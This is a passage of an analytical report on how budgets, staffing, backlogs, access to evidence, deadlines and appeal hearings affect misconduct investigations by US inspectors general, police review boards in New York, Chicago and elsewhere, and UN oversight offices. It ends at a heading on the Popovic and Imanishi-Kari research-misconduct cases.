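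The 2025 dismissals could help researchers separate these effects. Trump removed some inspectors general and kept others, so researchers could compare how the two groups of offices handled similar allegations before and after January 2025. The comparison would be confounded because he chose whom to dismiss and staff cuts hit many agencies in the same period. It would also require each case's opening and closing dates and the seniority of the accused, which are missing from the semiannual counts that Kempf and Cabrera used.

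## Budgets, staffing and backlogs

An agency head who cannot dismiss an investigator may still be able to cut the investigator's budget. Whoever sets the budget can use it to punish an office for an unwelcome report or discourage it from starting another. An office can also fall behind because it has too few investigators for its caseload, even when nobody is trying to weaken it. Either problem can lead to fewer and slower investigations, so annual statistics rarely show which is the cause. The remedies differ, because an office that faces retaliation needs a budget that the people it investigates can't change, while an overloaded one needs a budget that grows with the number of complaints.

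Much of the evidence of retaliation comes from inspectors general themselves. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, sent questionnaires to all 64 statutory offices for *Inspectors General: Many Lack Essential Tools for Independence*, shortly before the Inspector General Act's 30th anniversary in 2008, and 49 replied. Some agency heads had responded to unwelcome reports by refusing to request money for the office or threatening to withhold it. One inspector general said the agency head had refused to promote a senior member of his staff in retaliation for an investigation. Another needed the agency head's approval for every expense. The agency heads might have called these decisions ordinary cost-cutting. Thirteen of the offices had six or fewer staff, so even a small cut could remove a large share of their investigators.

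### Four ways to protect a budget

Public money usually reaches an investigator's office in steps. The office estimates what it needs, the executive proposes a figure, the legislature votes on it, a budget office releases the money, and the investigator's office hires staff. Each of the usual protections covers only some of these steps.

A separate budget line lists the office's funding as its own entry in the budget that the legislature votes on. Without one, an agency head can cut the office's funding within a larger administrative budget and few outsiders will notice. In 1988, Congress required separate lines for inspectors general appointed by the president, but not for those appointed by agency heads. A separate line makes a cut visible but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't show how much the office originally asked for.

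The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 lets inspectors general tell Congress when the president requests too little money for their offices. The president's budget must show each inspector general's own estimate beside the amount the president requests. If the inspector general concludes that the president's figure would substantially inhibit the office's work, the budget must also include the inspector general's comments. If an inspector general asks for $50 million and the president proposes $40 million, Congress sees both figures and any objection. Congress can still vote for $40 million, and fear of dismissal may deter an inspector general from objecting.

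A 2011 United Nations report recommended a stronger version, in which the investigators' own budget estimate would go to an audit committee and then to the governing body. The organization's head could comment on the figure but not change it. Roscher (2020), in *Review of the state of the investigation function*, examined the idea again for the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the whole UN system. The investigation offices' budgets still went through the ordinary process, run by managers the offices might have to investigate, which Roscher warned could invite interference. But Roscher also thought the 2011 procedure might not fit the organizations' budget rules, and settled for having audit committees review budgets and staffing, a task most of them already had. People from the oversight offices and committees told Roscher they had no major concerns about management's part in recruitment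 and administration.

A floor is a legal minimum for the investigators' funding or staffing, set as a share of the overseen body's budget or headcount. With a 1% floor, a police budget of $2 billion guarantees the investigators $20 million, and the guarantee grows if the police budget does. This prevents a spiteful cut below the minimum, if the people who calculate it do so fairly. However, the floor depends on the size of the police force, not the number of complaints about it.

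Funding investigators from outside the institution takes the decision about their budget away from its managers. The money might come from a levy on many organizations or from a legislature's own budget. The investigators then depend on whoever controls that source and on anyone who can block the payment.

### The inspectors general's council loses its funding

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains the staff of federal inspectors general, sets standards and runs shared websites. Its Integrity Committee investigates complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) explains that the council's 74 members each contribute a share of their annual funding before the fiscal year begins. The money goes into a revolving fund, which does not expire and held $23.8 million at the start of fiscal 2025.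 No single agency head can therefore cut off the council's funding, and a lapse in annual appropriations should not stop its work.

But the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, still has to release the money, a step called apportionment. In late September 2025, it told the council that it would not do so for fiscal 2026. The council's acting chair told lawmakers that the fund had money available, according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*. OMB gave the conduct of inspectors general, not a shortage of money, as its reason. Its spokesperson called them "corrupt, partisan" and accused some of lying to the public, according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*.

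The council furloughed staff, and its own website, the shared report library Oversight.gov and the sites of many inspectors general went offline. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two House Democrats, put the withheld sum at $28 million or more and listed 28 offices that relied on the council's systems. Their letter is partisan, and in it they call the withholding illegal. But two Republican committee chairs, Collins and Grassley (2025), also wrote that Congress had already provided the money, and asked OMB for its legal authority to withhold the funds. Bogardus (2025) reported in *Watchdog websites go dark as White House cuts funds* that at many agencies the public could neither read investigation reports nor file whistleblower complaints online. Some offices put up basic replacement sites.

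Individual inspectors general kept their own budgets and investigators, so open cases could continue, and the damage was mainly to intake. An office whose complaint form is offline will probably receive fewer complaints, which will make its workload look lighter in its statistics. I have seen no estimate of how many complaints the offices lost.

In November 2025 OMB released $4.3 million, enough to fund the council until 30 January 2026, according to MeriTalk. That is 29% of the council's fiscal 2025 operating budget, to cover a third of the year. By releasing money for only a few months, OMB kept the power to withhold funds again in January. A separate budget line would not have helped the council, because the money had already passed every step except release.

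### Chicago's budget floors

Chicago law sets minimum budgets for three oversight bodies. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA) investigates complaints against police officers, an elected commission works on police policy, and the city's inspector general covers the rest of the government. In *Departmental budgets fall short of mandatory minimums for city oversight agencies* (2025), the Better Government Association, a local watchdog group, compared each minimum with the money in the body's own budget.

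| Body | Legal floor | Average yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 1% of police appropriations, excluding grants | $2.5 million since 2018 |
| Police policy commission | 0.22% of the same sum | $0.3 million since 2022 |
| Inspector general | 0.14% of city appropriations, after adjustments | $5.4 million since 2019 |

The city's budget office disagrees, and told ABC7 Chicago in *Chicago's oversight agencies fall short of mandatory budget floors, BGA Policy finds* that the city fully complies. The ordinance refers to appropriations "available to pay for the expenses" of each body, so the office adds an estimate of staff pensions and benefits to each body's budget. Chicago pays these from a central account. That reading is defensible, since pensions are a real cost of employing investigators. But the office leaves out police pensions and benefits when it calculates the 1%. COPA has met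 its floor only when the city counts benefits for COPA and not for the police. Counting them for both raises COPA's average shortfall to $4.3 million a year.

Pensions weaken the inspector general's budget floor in another way. The floor is 0.14% of the city budget, but the law excludes pension costs above their 2014 level from that calculation. The excluded costs grew from about $500 million in 2016 to $2.4 billion in 2025, which lowered the floor by $3.4 million in 2025. Rising pension costs also increase the benefits that the city counts as funding for the inspector general, although they give the office no more money to spend on investigations.

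The floor also did not prevent proposals for deep cuts. The Better Government Association's *Civilian Office of Police Accountability BGA Policy 2025 Budget Snapshot* (2024) records a proposal to cut COPA's appropriation by almost 10%, to $15.1 million. The association's *2026 Budget Snapshot* (2025) reports that the city proposed $15.8 million for 2026, although its own budget office put the floor at about $20.3 million.

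Annette Guzman, the city's budget director, objects to budget floors in principle because they relieve department heads of the responsibility to economize. She has a point if an office cannot use the budget it already has. From February to September 2025, an average of 17.6% of COPA's full-time posts were vacant, compared with 11.2% across the city. Her argument is weaker if the city's own hiring controls kept those posts empty.

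### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office has 30 open cases and six investigators who each complete ten investigations a year, or 60 in total. If 72 new cases pass its screening each year, the backlog grows by 12 cases a year.

| End of year | Open cases | Months a new case will take |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 6 |
| 1 | 42 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 54 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 66 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 78 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 90 | 18 |

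In the last column, we assume that the office handles cases in the order they arrive. If nothing changes, a case opened after five years takes three times as long as one opened at the start, even though the investigators work just as fast.

The office could instead screen more strictly. Turning away 12 more cases a year would keep a backlog of 90 from growing. To get back to 30 within two years, the office would have to turn away 42 of the 72 cases each year. It could also make its inquiries shallower, perhaps by interviewing fewer witnesses. Cutting the work on each case by a sixth would let the same six people complete 72 a year.

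Stricter screening tends to raise the substantiation rate. Shallower inquiries tend to lower it, because investigators fail to prove some allegations that another interview would have confirmed. Delay can also lower it.

Hiring reduces the backlog slowly. A seventh investigator raises output to 70 cases a year, still two fewer than arrive. An eighth raises it to 80, and the backlog falls by eight a year, so returning from 90 to 30 takes seven and a half years. A temporary team would suit the old cases better, since the 60 surplus cases need six investigator-years of work. Roscher recommends preparing for such peaks with reserve funds, lists of vetted consultants and investigators on loan from other organizations. However, consultants need training and supervision, and the office loses their knowledge when they leave.

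UN offices have also had heavy caseloads. Complaints across 18 UN organizations rose from 1,868 in 2013 to 2,797 in 2017, and new investigations rose from 1,169 to 1,570. An association of fraud examiners suggests four or five fraud cases per investigator at a time. The World Health Organization had 35 cases per investigator in 2017, and the International Labour Organization had 80 while one of its posts was vacant. Many offices gave priority to sexual misconduct and fraud, so other allegations had to wait.

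A city council hiring freeze led the police accountability office in Berkeley, California, to announce that it would recommend closing ten active misconduct complaints (*ODPA Statement on City Council Hiring Freeze and Impact on Investigative Operations*, 2025). The city's rules allow a complaint to be closed, whatever its merits, when staff fail to finish investigating it in time. The council's freeze therefore also affected which complaints against the city's police would get an answer.

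### New York closes whole categories of complaint

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates police officers, has been independent of the police department since 1993. The City Charter requires its headcount to equal at least 0.65% of the department's. A 2022 analysis, *Funding for Staff at City's Police Review Agency Meets Mandated Level*, found that the proposed budget paid for 265 posts, more than the charter required. But about a quarter of the posts were vacant, so the ratio of actual staff to officers was below the minimum.

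Complaints then rose faster than the board's budget or staff. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations*, the board received 3,326 complaints in fiscal 2021 and 5,575 in fiscal 2025, an increase of 68%. Over the same period, its adopted budget grew by 43% and its actual staff by 29%, from 181 to 234.

In January 2024, the board stopped investigating several kinds of allegation unless the same complaint included one it still investigated. The list included discourtesy, threats the officer did not carry out, refusal to give a name or shield number, forcible removal to a hospital, and untruthful statements. The board's director added property seizures to the list at a 2025 hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Budget constraints forcing closure of NYPD misconduct complaints without investigation* (2025).

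The board closed 614 complaints on these grounds in fiscal 2024, or 11% of those it received, and 1,479 in fiscal 2025, or 27%. Much of the increase is because New York's fiscal year starts in July, so the policy covered only half of fiscal 2024. At the same rate, the board would have closed about 1,230 in a full year.

A published list of categories is at least easier to check than case-by-case dismissal. Outsiders can count the closures, and investigators cannot quietly apply the rule only to well-connected officers. But officers can also read the list and learn that a complaint of discourtesy alone will be dismissed. The closures also make substantiation rates harder to interpret. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the board substantiated 1,375 complaints, which is 40% of those it fully investigated but only 16% of all those it closed.

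### When cases wait on someone else

Extra investigators shorten a queue only if the cases in it are waiting for an investigator. Suppose investigators complete 60 reports a year, but the panel that must vote on them can handle only 50. The backlog of reports awaiting a vote grows by ten a year. If the office hires two more investigators and completes 80 reports a year, the backlog grows by 30 a year, and the panel still decides only 50.

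At New York's board, a panel of at least three members must vote on every completed investigation. The Comptroller found that cases waited an average of 5.1 months for the board to assign them to a panel, more than a third of the 13.4 months the average full investigation took. In December 2025, 1,255 cases were waiting. The board closed about 200 full investigations a month over the audit period, and at that rate Little's law implies an average wait of over six months.

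The board could convene five panels at once when all 15 seats were filled, but it had vacancies throughout the period and usually convened three or four. The charter gives the mayor, the City Council and other appointing authorities 60 days to fill a seat, but one of the council's seats had been empty for more than two years. Filling that seat would probably have shortened the wait more than hiring another investigator.

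Atlanta's City Council raised the number of investigators at its police review board to five and the board's budget from $1.6 million to over $2 million. The board still finished 2025 without completing a review of any death involving an officer, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta goes another year without completing citizen review of officer-involved deaths* (2025). Its chair said the board could not control how quickly the police, the district attorney and the state investigation bureau sent it closed cases.

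Access to extra money did not prevent long investigations at the federal council's Integrity Committee either. The committee can draw more from the council's revolving fund when its investigations cost more than planned, and in 2023 it spent $1.2 million after planning for $800,000. The five investigations that GAO reviewed took between 427 and 1,246 days, against a legal limit of 150. The offices of other inspectors general carry out the committee's investigations, and they failed to send 37 of 90 required monthly updates. GAO did not choose the five cases to be representative, and it did not test whether more staff would have sped them up.

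### Budget requests and measured effects

Offices that ask for money have an incentive to blame delays on underfunding. New York's board said Mayor Eric Adams's budget cuts had forced it to suspend investigations (FOX 5 NY, *NYPD oversight body forced to halt investigations amid budget cuts*). The Comptroller's figures partly support this. Authorized posts fell from 259 in fiscal 2023 to 244 in fiscal 2024, but the adopted budget rose from $23.5 million to $25.4 million, and actual staff fell by only one, to 220. Complaints rose by 20% in the same year, which probably explains more of the shortage than the cuts do.

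In *CCRB Testifies to City Council on Agency Budget* (2026), the board requested more money and reported that full investigations took an average of 432 days in 2025, the fastest in five years. The board had added staff since 2021, but it had also stopped investigating about a quarter of its complaints, and either change could have shortened investigations. The Comptroller calculated a lower average of 416 days for January 2024 to June 2025. That period includes 2024, which was slower than 2025 by the board's account, so the two figures probably use different start or end points.

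The UN Secretariat's Office of Internal Oversight Services offers better evidence that staffing matters, although it only compares one office at two points in time. Roscher reports that the office's vacancy rate fell from 25–30% in 2015 to 5–6% in 2019, while the average investigation shortened from 15.8 months to 10.7, even though reports of misconduct rose from 493 to 1,262 over the same period. Roscher credits better management, so it is hard to isolate the effect of filling the vacancies.

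The improvement may also be smaller than the averages suggest. The office had 116 open investigations at the end of 2015 and issued 106 reports that year, so clearing its open cases at that pace would have taken about 13 months. By 2019 both numbers had more than doubled, to 309 open investigations and 275 reports, so clearing the open cases would have taken about 13.5 months.

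## Access to evidence, referrals and deadlines

An investigator who has time to work on a case may still have to wait for records from another office, an interview with someone who has resigned, a prosecutor's decision, or a lawyer's comments on a draft report. US legislators have mostly tried to reduce these delays by strengthening investigators' powers to obtain evidence, which inspectors general ask for, and by setting deadlines for finishing. Inspectors general routinely miss those deadlines.

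### Getting hold of records

The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to all of their own agency's records. They can also subpoena documents from companies and private individuals, and a court can enforce the subpoena. They cannot subpoena other federal agencies, so they have to ask those agencies for help. Their right of access inside their own agency is also hard to enforce. If officials stall, inspectors general can do little except complain to the agency head and to Congress, as 47 of them did in their 2014 letter.

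A separate law gives Christopher Fox, the inspector general of the US Intelligence Community, direct access to the information, people and facilities he needs, and an agency cannot refuse him merely because the material is classified. But the 18 intelligence organizations he oversees control their own systems and records. Fox told the House intelligence committee that their delaying tactics can stretch an investigation from weeks to months or years (*Statement for the Record*, 2026).

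Fox's most detailed example is a complaint he received in January 2026 about an intelligence agency that had investigated employees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The law gave him 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible and urgent. He asked for the agency's records, and one of his investigators asked the agency's own inspector general about any related reviews. That office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun a review of the same matter eight days earlier. Fox had to decide on the fourteenth day without being confident that he had the evidence. He does not name the agency, and his statement gives only his side of the dispute.

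Some investigators need permission before they can investigate. In 2021 the Justice Department's inspector general could examine professional misconduct by the department's lawyers only if the deputy attorney general agreed, because that work belonged to the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR). In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, Horowitz told senators that deputies had refused every such request. One request concerned the agreement by federal prosecutors in Florida not to prosecute Jeffrey Epstein.

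### Questioning current and former employees

An employer can order its staff to answer an investigator's questions and discipline those who refuse. This duty to cooperate is one of the main advantages of an internal investigation, but it ends when the employee leaves. When Horowitz testified, most inspectors general could subpoena documents but not testimony, so former employees, contractors' staff and other outsiders spoke to them only if they chose to. Horowitz said this limit had undermined or significantly delayed nearly every major review his office had completed since 2012. Jeff Sessions, a former attorney general, had declined an interview about the department's "zero tolerance" immigration policy, and nobody could compel him to give one.

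Resignations also affect substantiation rates. Horowitz's office found that in more than 10% of the misconduct cases pending before the FBI's disciplinary office in fiscal 2017 and 2018, the employee left before the process ended. The FBI closed those cases without regularly recording whether the evidence substantiated the allegation. Employees with the most to hide are probably the most likely to resign, so a rate that excludes them will be somewhat too low.

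A testimonial subpoena would compel these witnesses to appear. The main objections are that an unelected investigator could summon private citizens, and that an interview could disrupt a criminal case. The bill that Horowitz supported therefore let the attorney general object to a subpoena and had a panel of inspectors general oversee the use of subpoenas. Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector general this power in 2009, and Horowitz said the office had used it sparingly.

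### Waiting for prosecutors

Suppose an investigator suspects a purchasing officer of taking bribes. The officer's employer wants to question her at once and dismiss her if she is guilty. Prosecutors want evidence they can use in court, and a compelled interview can make that evidence unusable. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers had answered questions about fixing traffic tickets because they would have been fired for staying silent. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use those answers to convict them, though an employer can still order an employee to talk.

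A compelled interview can also make other evidence unusable, because prosecutors may have to prove that none of it came from the interview. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his compelled testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An early interview also shows a suspect what investigators know, which gives her time to warn others or destroy records.

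Internal investigators therefore usually refer a possible crime to prosecutors and put off interviewing the suspect until the prosecutors decline the case or finish it. Inspectors general must promptly report suspected federal crimes to the attorney general, but prosecutors have no general deadline for replying. Meanwhile, the internal investigators can often keep collecting documents, and the employer can move the suspect to other work.

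Fox gave the committee examples of long waits. In February 2023 his office learned that an intelligence employee had bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company. His investigators waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute, and the employee meanwhile kept their job and security clearance. In June 2021 a contractor searched 159 people's security files without authorization. The investigators had to wait 16 months for coordination with the FBI before they could interview the contractor. Removing the contractor from intelligence work took another 15 months.

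The third investigation, opened in March 2021, concerned a former senior official who had joined a large contractor and contacted intelligence employees to influence the award of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The investigators could not compel the former official to talk, and coordination with the Justice Department was slow. They held the first interview in December 2024, 45 months after opening the case.

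Fox had a reason to pick slow cases because he was asking Congress for more power. He gave no average for the rest. His office had completed 11 investigations in the latest six months and had more than 30 open. At that pace, clearing the open cases would take at least 16 months, so his ordinary cases were probably slow too. Prosecutors did not cause all of the harm he described. An agency can normally suspend a security clearance without waiting for a decision on charges, and the 15-month wait for the contractor's removal came after the interview.

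In June 2026, two Republican committee chairs introduced a bill to give Fox's office law-enforcement powers. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2026), inspectors general typically use subpoenas and warrants to prepare a whole case before submitting it to the Justice Department, but Fox's office cannot. Prosecutors could probably decide faster with a complete file, but the bill would not set them a deadline.

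Fox also told the committee that the bill would let his investigators compel testimony. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026) does not mention testimonial subpoenas. It extends an existing provision to his office, covering powers such as making arrests and seeking warrants. A search warrant might have produced documents in the third case, but it could not have forced the former official to give an interview.

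Defense Department cases provide a rough check on how much such powers help. The department's inspector general investigates reprisals against people who report wrongdoing, and has been able to compel testimony since 2009. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2015) found that the reprisal investigations this office closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014 still took an average of 443 days. The power probably matters less there than in Fox's third case, because many of the witnesses are serving personnel who must cooperate anyway.

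### Review and drafting

In the armed services, each organizational level of the service reviews a field investigator's report on a reprisal complaint before it goes to the Defense Department's inspector general. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) reports that, according to officials, every layer of review adds time. Officials at the Defense inspector general's office gave lengthy report reviews as one reason for their own late cases. All six field investigators GAO interviewed thought 180 days was too short for some investigations unless the investigator had a single case and no other duties.

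The department could not say how many days the services' cases spent in review. Each service kept its own case system, and the Defense inspector general's system lacked dates for some stages. Without those dates, managers cannot tell whether to hire investigators, simplify the review or press witnesses to reply sooner.

Dropping a review step saves time but removes a check against mistakes. The Integrity Committee, which investigates inspectors general, had a rule that a lawyer must confirm any decision to reject a complaint as frivolous. In January 2021, its chair let the program manager make that decision alone. From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, and the program manager forwarded 460 of them as cases for review. GAO warned that without the lawyer's check, complaints that deserved investigation might not get it.

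### The Integrity Committee's 150-day limit

The Integrity Committee's early steps have short deadlines. Representatives of the Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, have seven business days to decide whether a complaint belongs with their agencies. The committee should then consider the case at its next meeting, and should receive a written legal analysis seven days before it. To test compliance, GAO randomly sampled 80 of 458 cases and discarded one that was out of scope. It estimated that 24% of cases met every time limit for opening and review, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

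Among the cases that missed at least one requirement, one of the outside representatives was late in an estimated 49%, and the written analysis was late or missing in 46%. Some analyses were missing because the chair had allowed lawyers to brief members orally instead, which broke the written rules but may have saved time. The share of cases handled on time may therefore be somewhat higher than 24%. The estimate doesn't cover full investigations, because none of the sampled cases led to one.

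By law, a full investigation must finish within 150 days of referral. If the committee misses this deadline, its chair must promptly notify Congress and then brief the relevant congressional committees every 30 days until the case ends. GAO reviewed five investigations, chosen to cover different kinds of office and outcome, and all five missed the deadline by a wide margin. Committee officials blamed the delays on the difficulty of finding inspectors general willing to lend staff and treat the work as a priority.

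The committee also failed to give Congress 10 of the 73 updates due on these cases. Its lawyer called most of the omissions inadvertent and had no explanation for those in one investigation. The other 63 updates did not prevent one investigation from lasting more than three years.

### The Pentagon's 180-day limit

Defense Department policy gives investigators 180 days to report on a service member's reprisal complaint. If they cannot finish in time, the law requires them to write to the service member and senior officials with the reasons and an estimated completion date. GAO found in 2012 that the department generally neither met the deadline nor sent the required letters.

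GAO's 2015 review found little improvement. The 713 investigations closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014 took an average of 526 days, and 87% of them took more than 180. The Army's investigations averaged 618 days, and its longest took 2,353 days, or almost six and a half years. From a random sample of 124 case files closed in fiscal 2013, GAO estimated that 47% of the late cases had no letter on file. When investigators did send a letter, they typically sent it around day 353 and predicted that the case would take another 78 days. The median case in that group closed on day 488, 57 days after the predicted date.

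The average for closed cases also left out a large backlog. In September 2014 the department had 822 open reprisal cases, 57% of which had been filed at least a year earlier. The wait matters because, according to service officials, service members get no relief from a reprisal until the Defense inspector general approves a substantiated finding.

The limits for other kinds of case had a similar record. They were 240 days for civilian cases and 180 days for contractor cases. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* of 2017 found that the Defense inspector general missed them in about 83% of the investigations it closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014, and about 84% in 2015. In fiscal 2018 the office missed its goals in about 85% of reprisal and senior-official investigations. By then its reprisal caseload had nearly doubled in five years, so the limits may have been unrealistic for the staff it had.

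### What a missed deadline costs

The Pentagon and Integrity Committee limits require an investigator who is late to tell someone. Legislators have also written deadlines with other consequences.

| Case | Deadline | If the investigator is late |
|---|---|---|
| Military reprisal | 180 days | Investigators write to the service member and officials, and continue |
| Defense contractor reprisal | 180 days | Investigators need the complainant's consent for up to 180 more days |
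| Federal civilian reprisal, at the Office of Special Counsel | 120 days | The employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board |
| California police misconduct | One year | The employer loses the power to punish the officer |

A duty to report delays gives investigators little reason to hurry, because reporting one has almost no consequences for them. The right to go elsewhere gives complainants some leverage, but it did not make the Office of Special Counsel fast. Its investigations involving Defense Department civilians averaged 684 days in fiscal 2015, according to GAO. Some employees may have preferred a slow, free investigation to bringing their own case before the board.

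The California rule is a time bar that ends the power to discipline after one year, however strong the evidence. The year starts when someone with authority to open an investigation learns of the allegation, and it pauses while a criminal investigation or prosecution is pending. Supporters of time bars argue that an officer shouldn't live under an accusation indefinitely, and that witnesses' memories fade. The risk of losing a case to the deadline also makes managers pay attention to its progress.

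However, a time bar benefits anyone who can slow an investigation down. Suppose a case needs ten months of work and must be finished within twelve. If a friendly colleague of the accused takes three months to hand over records, the case is over. Under the Pentagon's rule, investigators would only have had to write a letter about the same delay. A manager could also protect someone without clearing them, by giving the case to an overloaded investigator and waiting. Complainants lose out too, even though they didn't cause the delay.

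In Fox's contractor case, a one-year deadline that did not pause for criminal proceedings would have expired before the first interview. Pausing the deadline lets investigators keep the case, but it gives the accused no protection against a slow prosecutor.

When a deadline starts to run also matters. New York's civil service law generally gives a public employer 18 months from the misconduct to begin disciplinary proceedings, unless the conduct would be a crime. New York City's police complaint board took an average of 13.4 months to complete a full investigation. Even if a person complained on the day of the incident, the police department would typically have less than five months left to bring charges.

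Deadlines can also apply to screening complaints. ABC News (2025) reported that in September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered non-credible complaints closed within seven business days and gave commanders' own investigations 30 days. The department's inspector general was investigating Hegseth at the time. Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) reports that Hegseth argued complainers and poor performers had taken over the process. House Oversight Democrats objected that his memo did not specify who would assess credibility.

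The memo also required updates every 14 days for the complainant, the accused and the accused's commander. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reports that Faith Williams of POGO thought the updates and the credibility check could help, but was troubled by what she saw as an assumption that complaints are false or malicious.

Officials who spoke to Reuters knew of no earlier time limit for assessing complaints, but the Defense inspector general had a 30-day goal for screening reprisal complaints from civilians and contractors. It met that goal in only 37% of cases in fiscal 2015. Unless screeners have become much faster since, a seven-day limit will force them to check less. If they reject complaints they have not had time to check, cases will move faster but screeners will miss misconduct.

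### Whether deadlines speed cases without lowering quality

GAO's reviews cannot show whether a deadline speeds up cases without making them less accurate, because they do not compare similar cases with and without one. The closest example of success is the Defense inspector general's civilian and contractor investigations, which fell from an average of 505 days in fiscal 2013 to 406 in fiscal 2015. Six security-clearance and intelligence cases that the office closed in 2015 account for part of that drop. Excluding cases of that kind, the average fell from 504 days to 434. The office had also hired more investigators in the preceding years.

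It may also have turned more cases away. It fully investigated only 103 of the 1,155 civilian and contractor cases it closed in those three years. POGO's *Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck* quotes a supervisory investigator who told GAO that the practice of declining cases "arose to improve timeliness". This is one person's account, but it is what we would expect when managers judge an office by its speed.

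In fiscal 2018 the Defense inspector general missed most of its time goals for investigations but met most of its quality goals. This is weak evidence that slower investigations are better, because many of the quality checks covered whether required documents were in the right folders and dates were in the case system. The checks on the military services' investigations also covered whether investigators had addressed every allegation and interviewed both the complainant and the subject. But an investigation can pass all these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion, and GAO did not compare the quality of late and on-time investigations.

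Both haste and delay can weaken a finding. Fox had to rule on a complaint before he trusted the evidence because of a 14-day limit. In one of the five Integrity Committee cases, the investigators concluded that an official had lacked candor when questioned, and they substantiated an allegation of inappropriate conduct. The committee attributed the official's answers to the four years that had passed since the events, and did not substantiate the allegation. The investigators and the committee also interpreted the law differently, so the delay may not have decided the outcome.

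GAO could see this disagreement because the committee had attached the investigators' report, including their conclusion, to its own report. The committee has since told investigators to stop saying whether they consider an allegation substantiated, so readers of its future reports may not be able to tell when it has overruled the investigators.

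## Hearings and appeals after a finding

The Integrity Committee overruled its investigators after reading their report. Many institutions instead let the accused contest a finding before someone who took no part in the investigation. Such a hearing can add months to a case and reverse its result. It also affects cases that never reach one, because investigators who expect a demanding hearing prepare differently and drop cases they think they would lose.

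### Types of hearing

In a review of the record, the reviewer reads the investigators' file and decides whether their conclusion was reasonable. In a fresh (*de novo*) hearing, the reviewer hears witnesses, lets the accused cross-examine them and decides the facts again. If two witnesses contradict each other and the investigators believed the first, a reviewer of the record will usually accept that choice when the file gives a sensible reason for it. At a fresh hearing, both witnesses testify and the reviewer may believe the second.

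Some reviewers decide the case, others only advise an official who can reject their advice, and one panel can do both. In *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), a panel of the US health department's Departmental Appeals Board cleared a biologist of research misconduct. The panel could only recommend that the department not debar her (exclude her from federal funding), but it had the final say on lesser penalties.

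| | Reviewer decides | Reviewer advises |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh hearing | Most US police arbitration; 1990s research-misconduct panels on lesser penalties | The same panels on debarment; judges in research cases under the 2005 rules |
| Limited review | Police Appeals Tribunal, England and Wales | Judges in US research cases since 2026 |

### How an expected hearing changes an investigation

A simple model shows how a hearing affects the work that comes before it. An office takes a case forward if

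p × V > C

where p is the chance that the hearing upholds the finding, V is the value to the office of an upheld finding, and C is the added cost of preparing and defending the case. We can measure V and C in weeks of investigators' time.

A hypothetical office has 100 investigations that point towards misconduct. Seventy of the accused are guilty and 30 are innocent, but the office knows only how strong the evidence looks. The office values an upheld finding at 40 weeks of work. At first, a reviewer reads the record and upholds every finding, and each case takes five extra weeks of work. Since 40 is more than five, the office pursues all 100 cases and makes 100 findings, of which 70 are correct.

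The institution then introduces a fresh hearing, which upholds findings against 90% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent. Preparing for it takes 20 weeks instead of five.

| Evidence | Cases | Guilty | Innocent | Would be upheld | Chance of being upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 40 | 5 | 37 | 82% |
| Middling | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Weak | 25 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 48% |

A case is now worth pursuing only if its chance of being upheld exceeds 50%, so the office drops the 25 weak cases. It takes the other 75 to a hearing, and 57 findings are upheld, of which 54 are correct. The share of findings that are correct has risen from 70% to 95%, but the number of findings has fallen by 43%, and each case that goes ahead takes 15 more weeks of work.

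The number of innocent people with a finding against them falls from 30 to three. But 16 guilty people now escape, ten because the office dropped their cases and six because they won at the hearing. The hearing also correctly reversed 12 findings against innocent people, but a count of its 18 reversals would not show which were correct. The hearing's statistics would also leave out the ten guilty people whose cases the office dropped.

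Investigators can also respond by strengthening a weak case. If four more weeks of interviews would raise its chance of success from 48% to 65%, the case becomes worth pursuing, because 0.65 × 40 = 26, which exceeds the total cost of 24. The office then makes more findings than in the example, but its cases take longer still.

Few offices make this calculation explicitly, and V varies from case to case. An executive with good lawyers lowers p and raises C, so an office that reasons this way may drop cases against powerful people first, unless it places a higher value on findings against them.

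### The US research-misconduct system

Universities and other institutions with research funding from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, investigate their own researchers first. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), an institution assesses an allegation, then holds an inquiry to decide whether a full investigation is warranted. If the accused scientist can appeal within the institution, it should normally wait for the outcome of the appeal before sending its record to the federal government.

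The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then checks whether the institution was timely, fair and thorough enough to support its conclusions. ORI can request more material and run its own analyses. It can close the case, make a federal finding of misconduct or negotiate a settlement. A scientist who settles gives up the right to contest the findings, so there is no hearing. If ORI makes a finding, it sends the scientist a charge letter, and the scientist has 30 days to appeal.

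If ORI makes no finding, the institution's own finding still stands. A scientist can therefore avoid any federal penalty and still lose their job over the same conduct.

### Popovic and Imanishi-Kari

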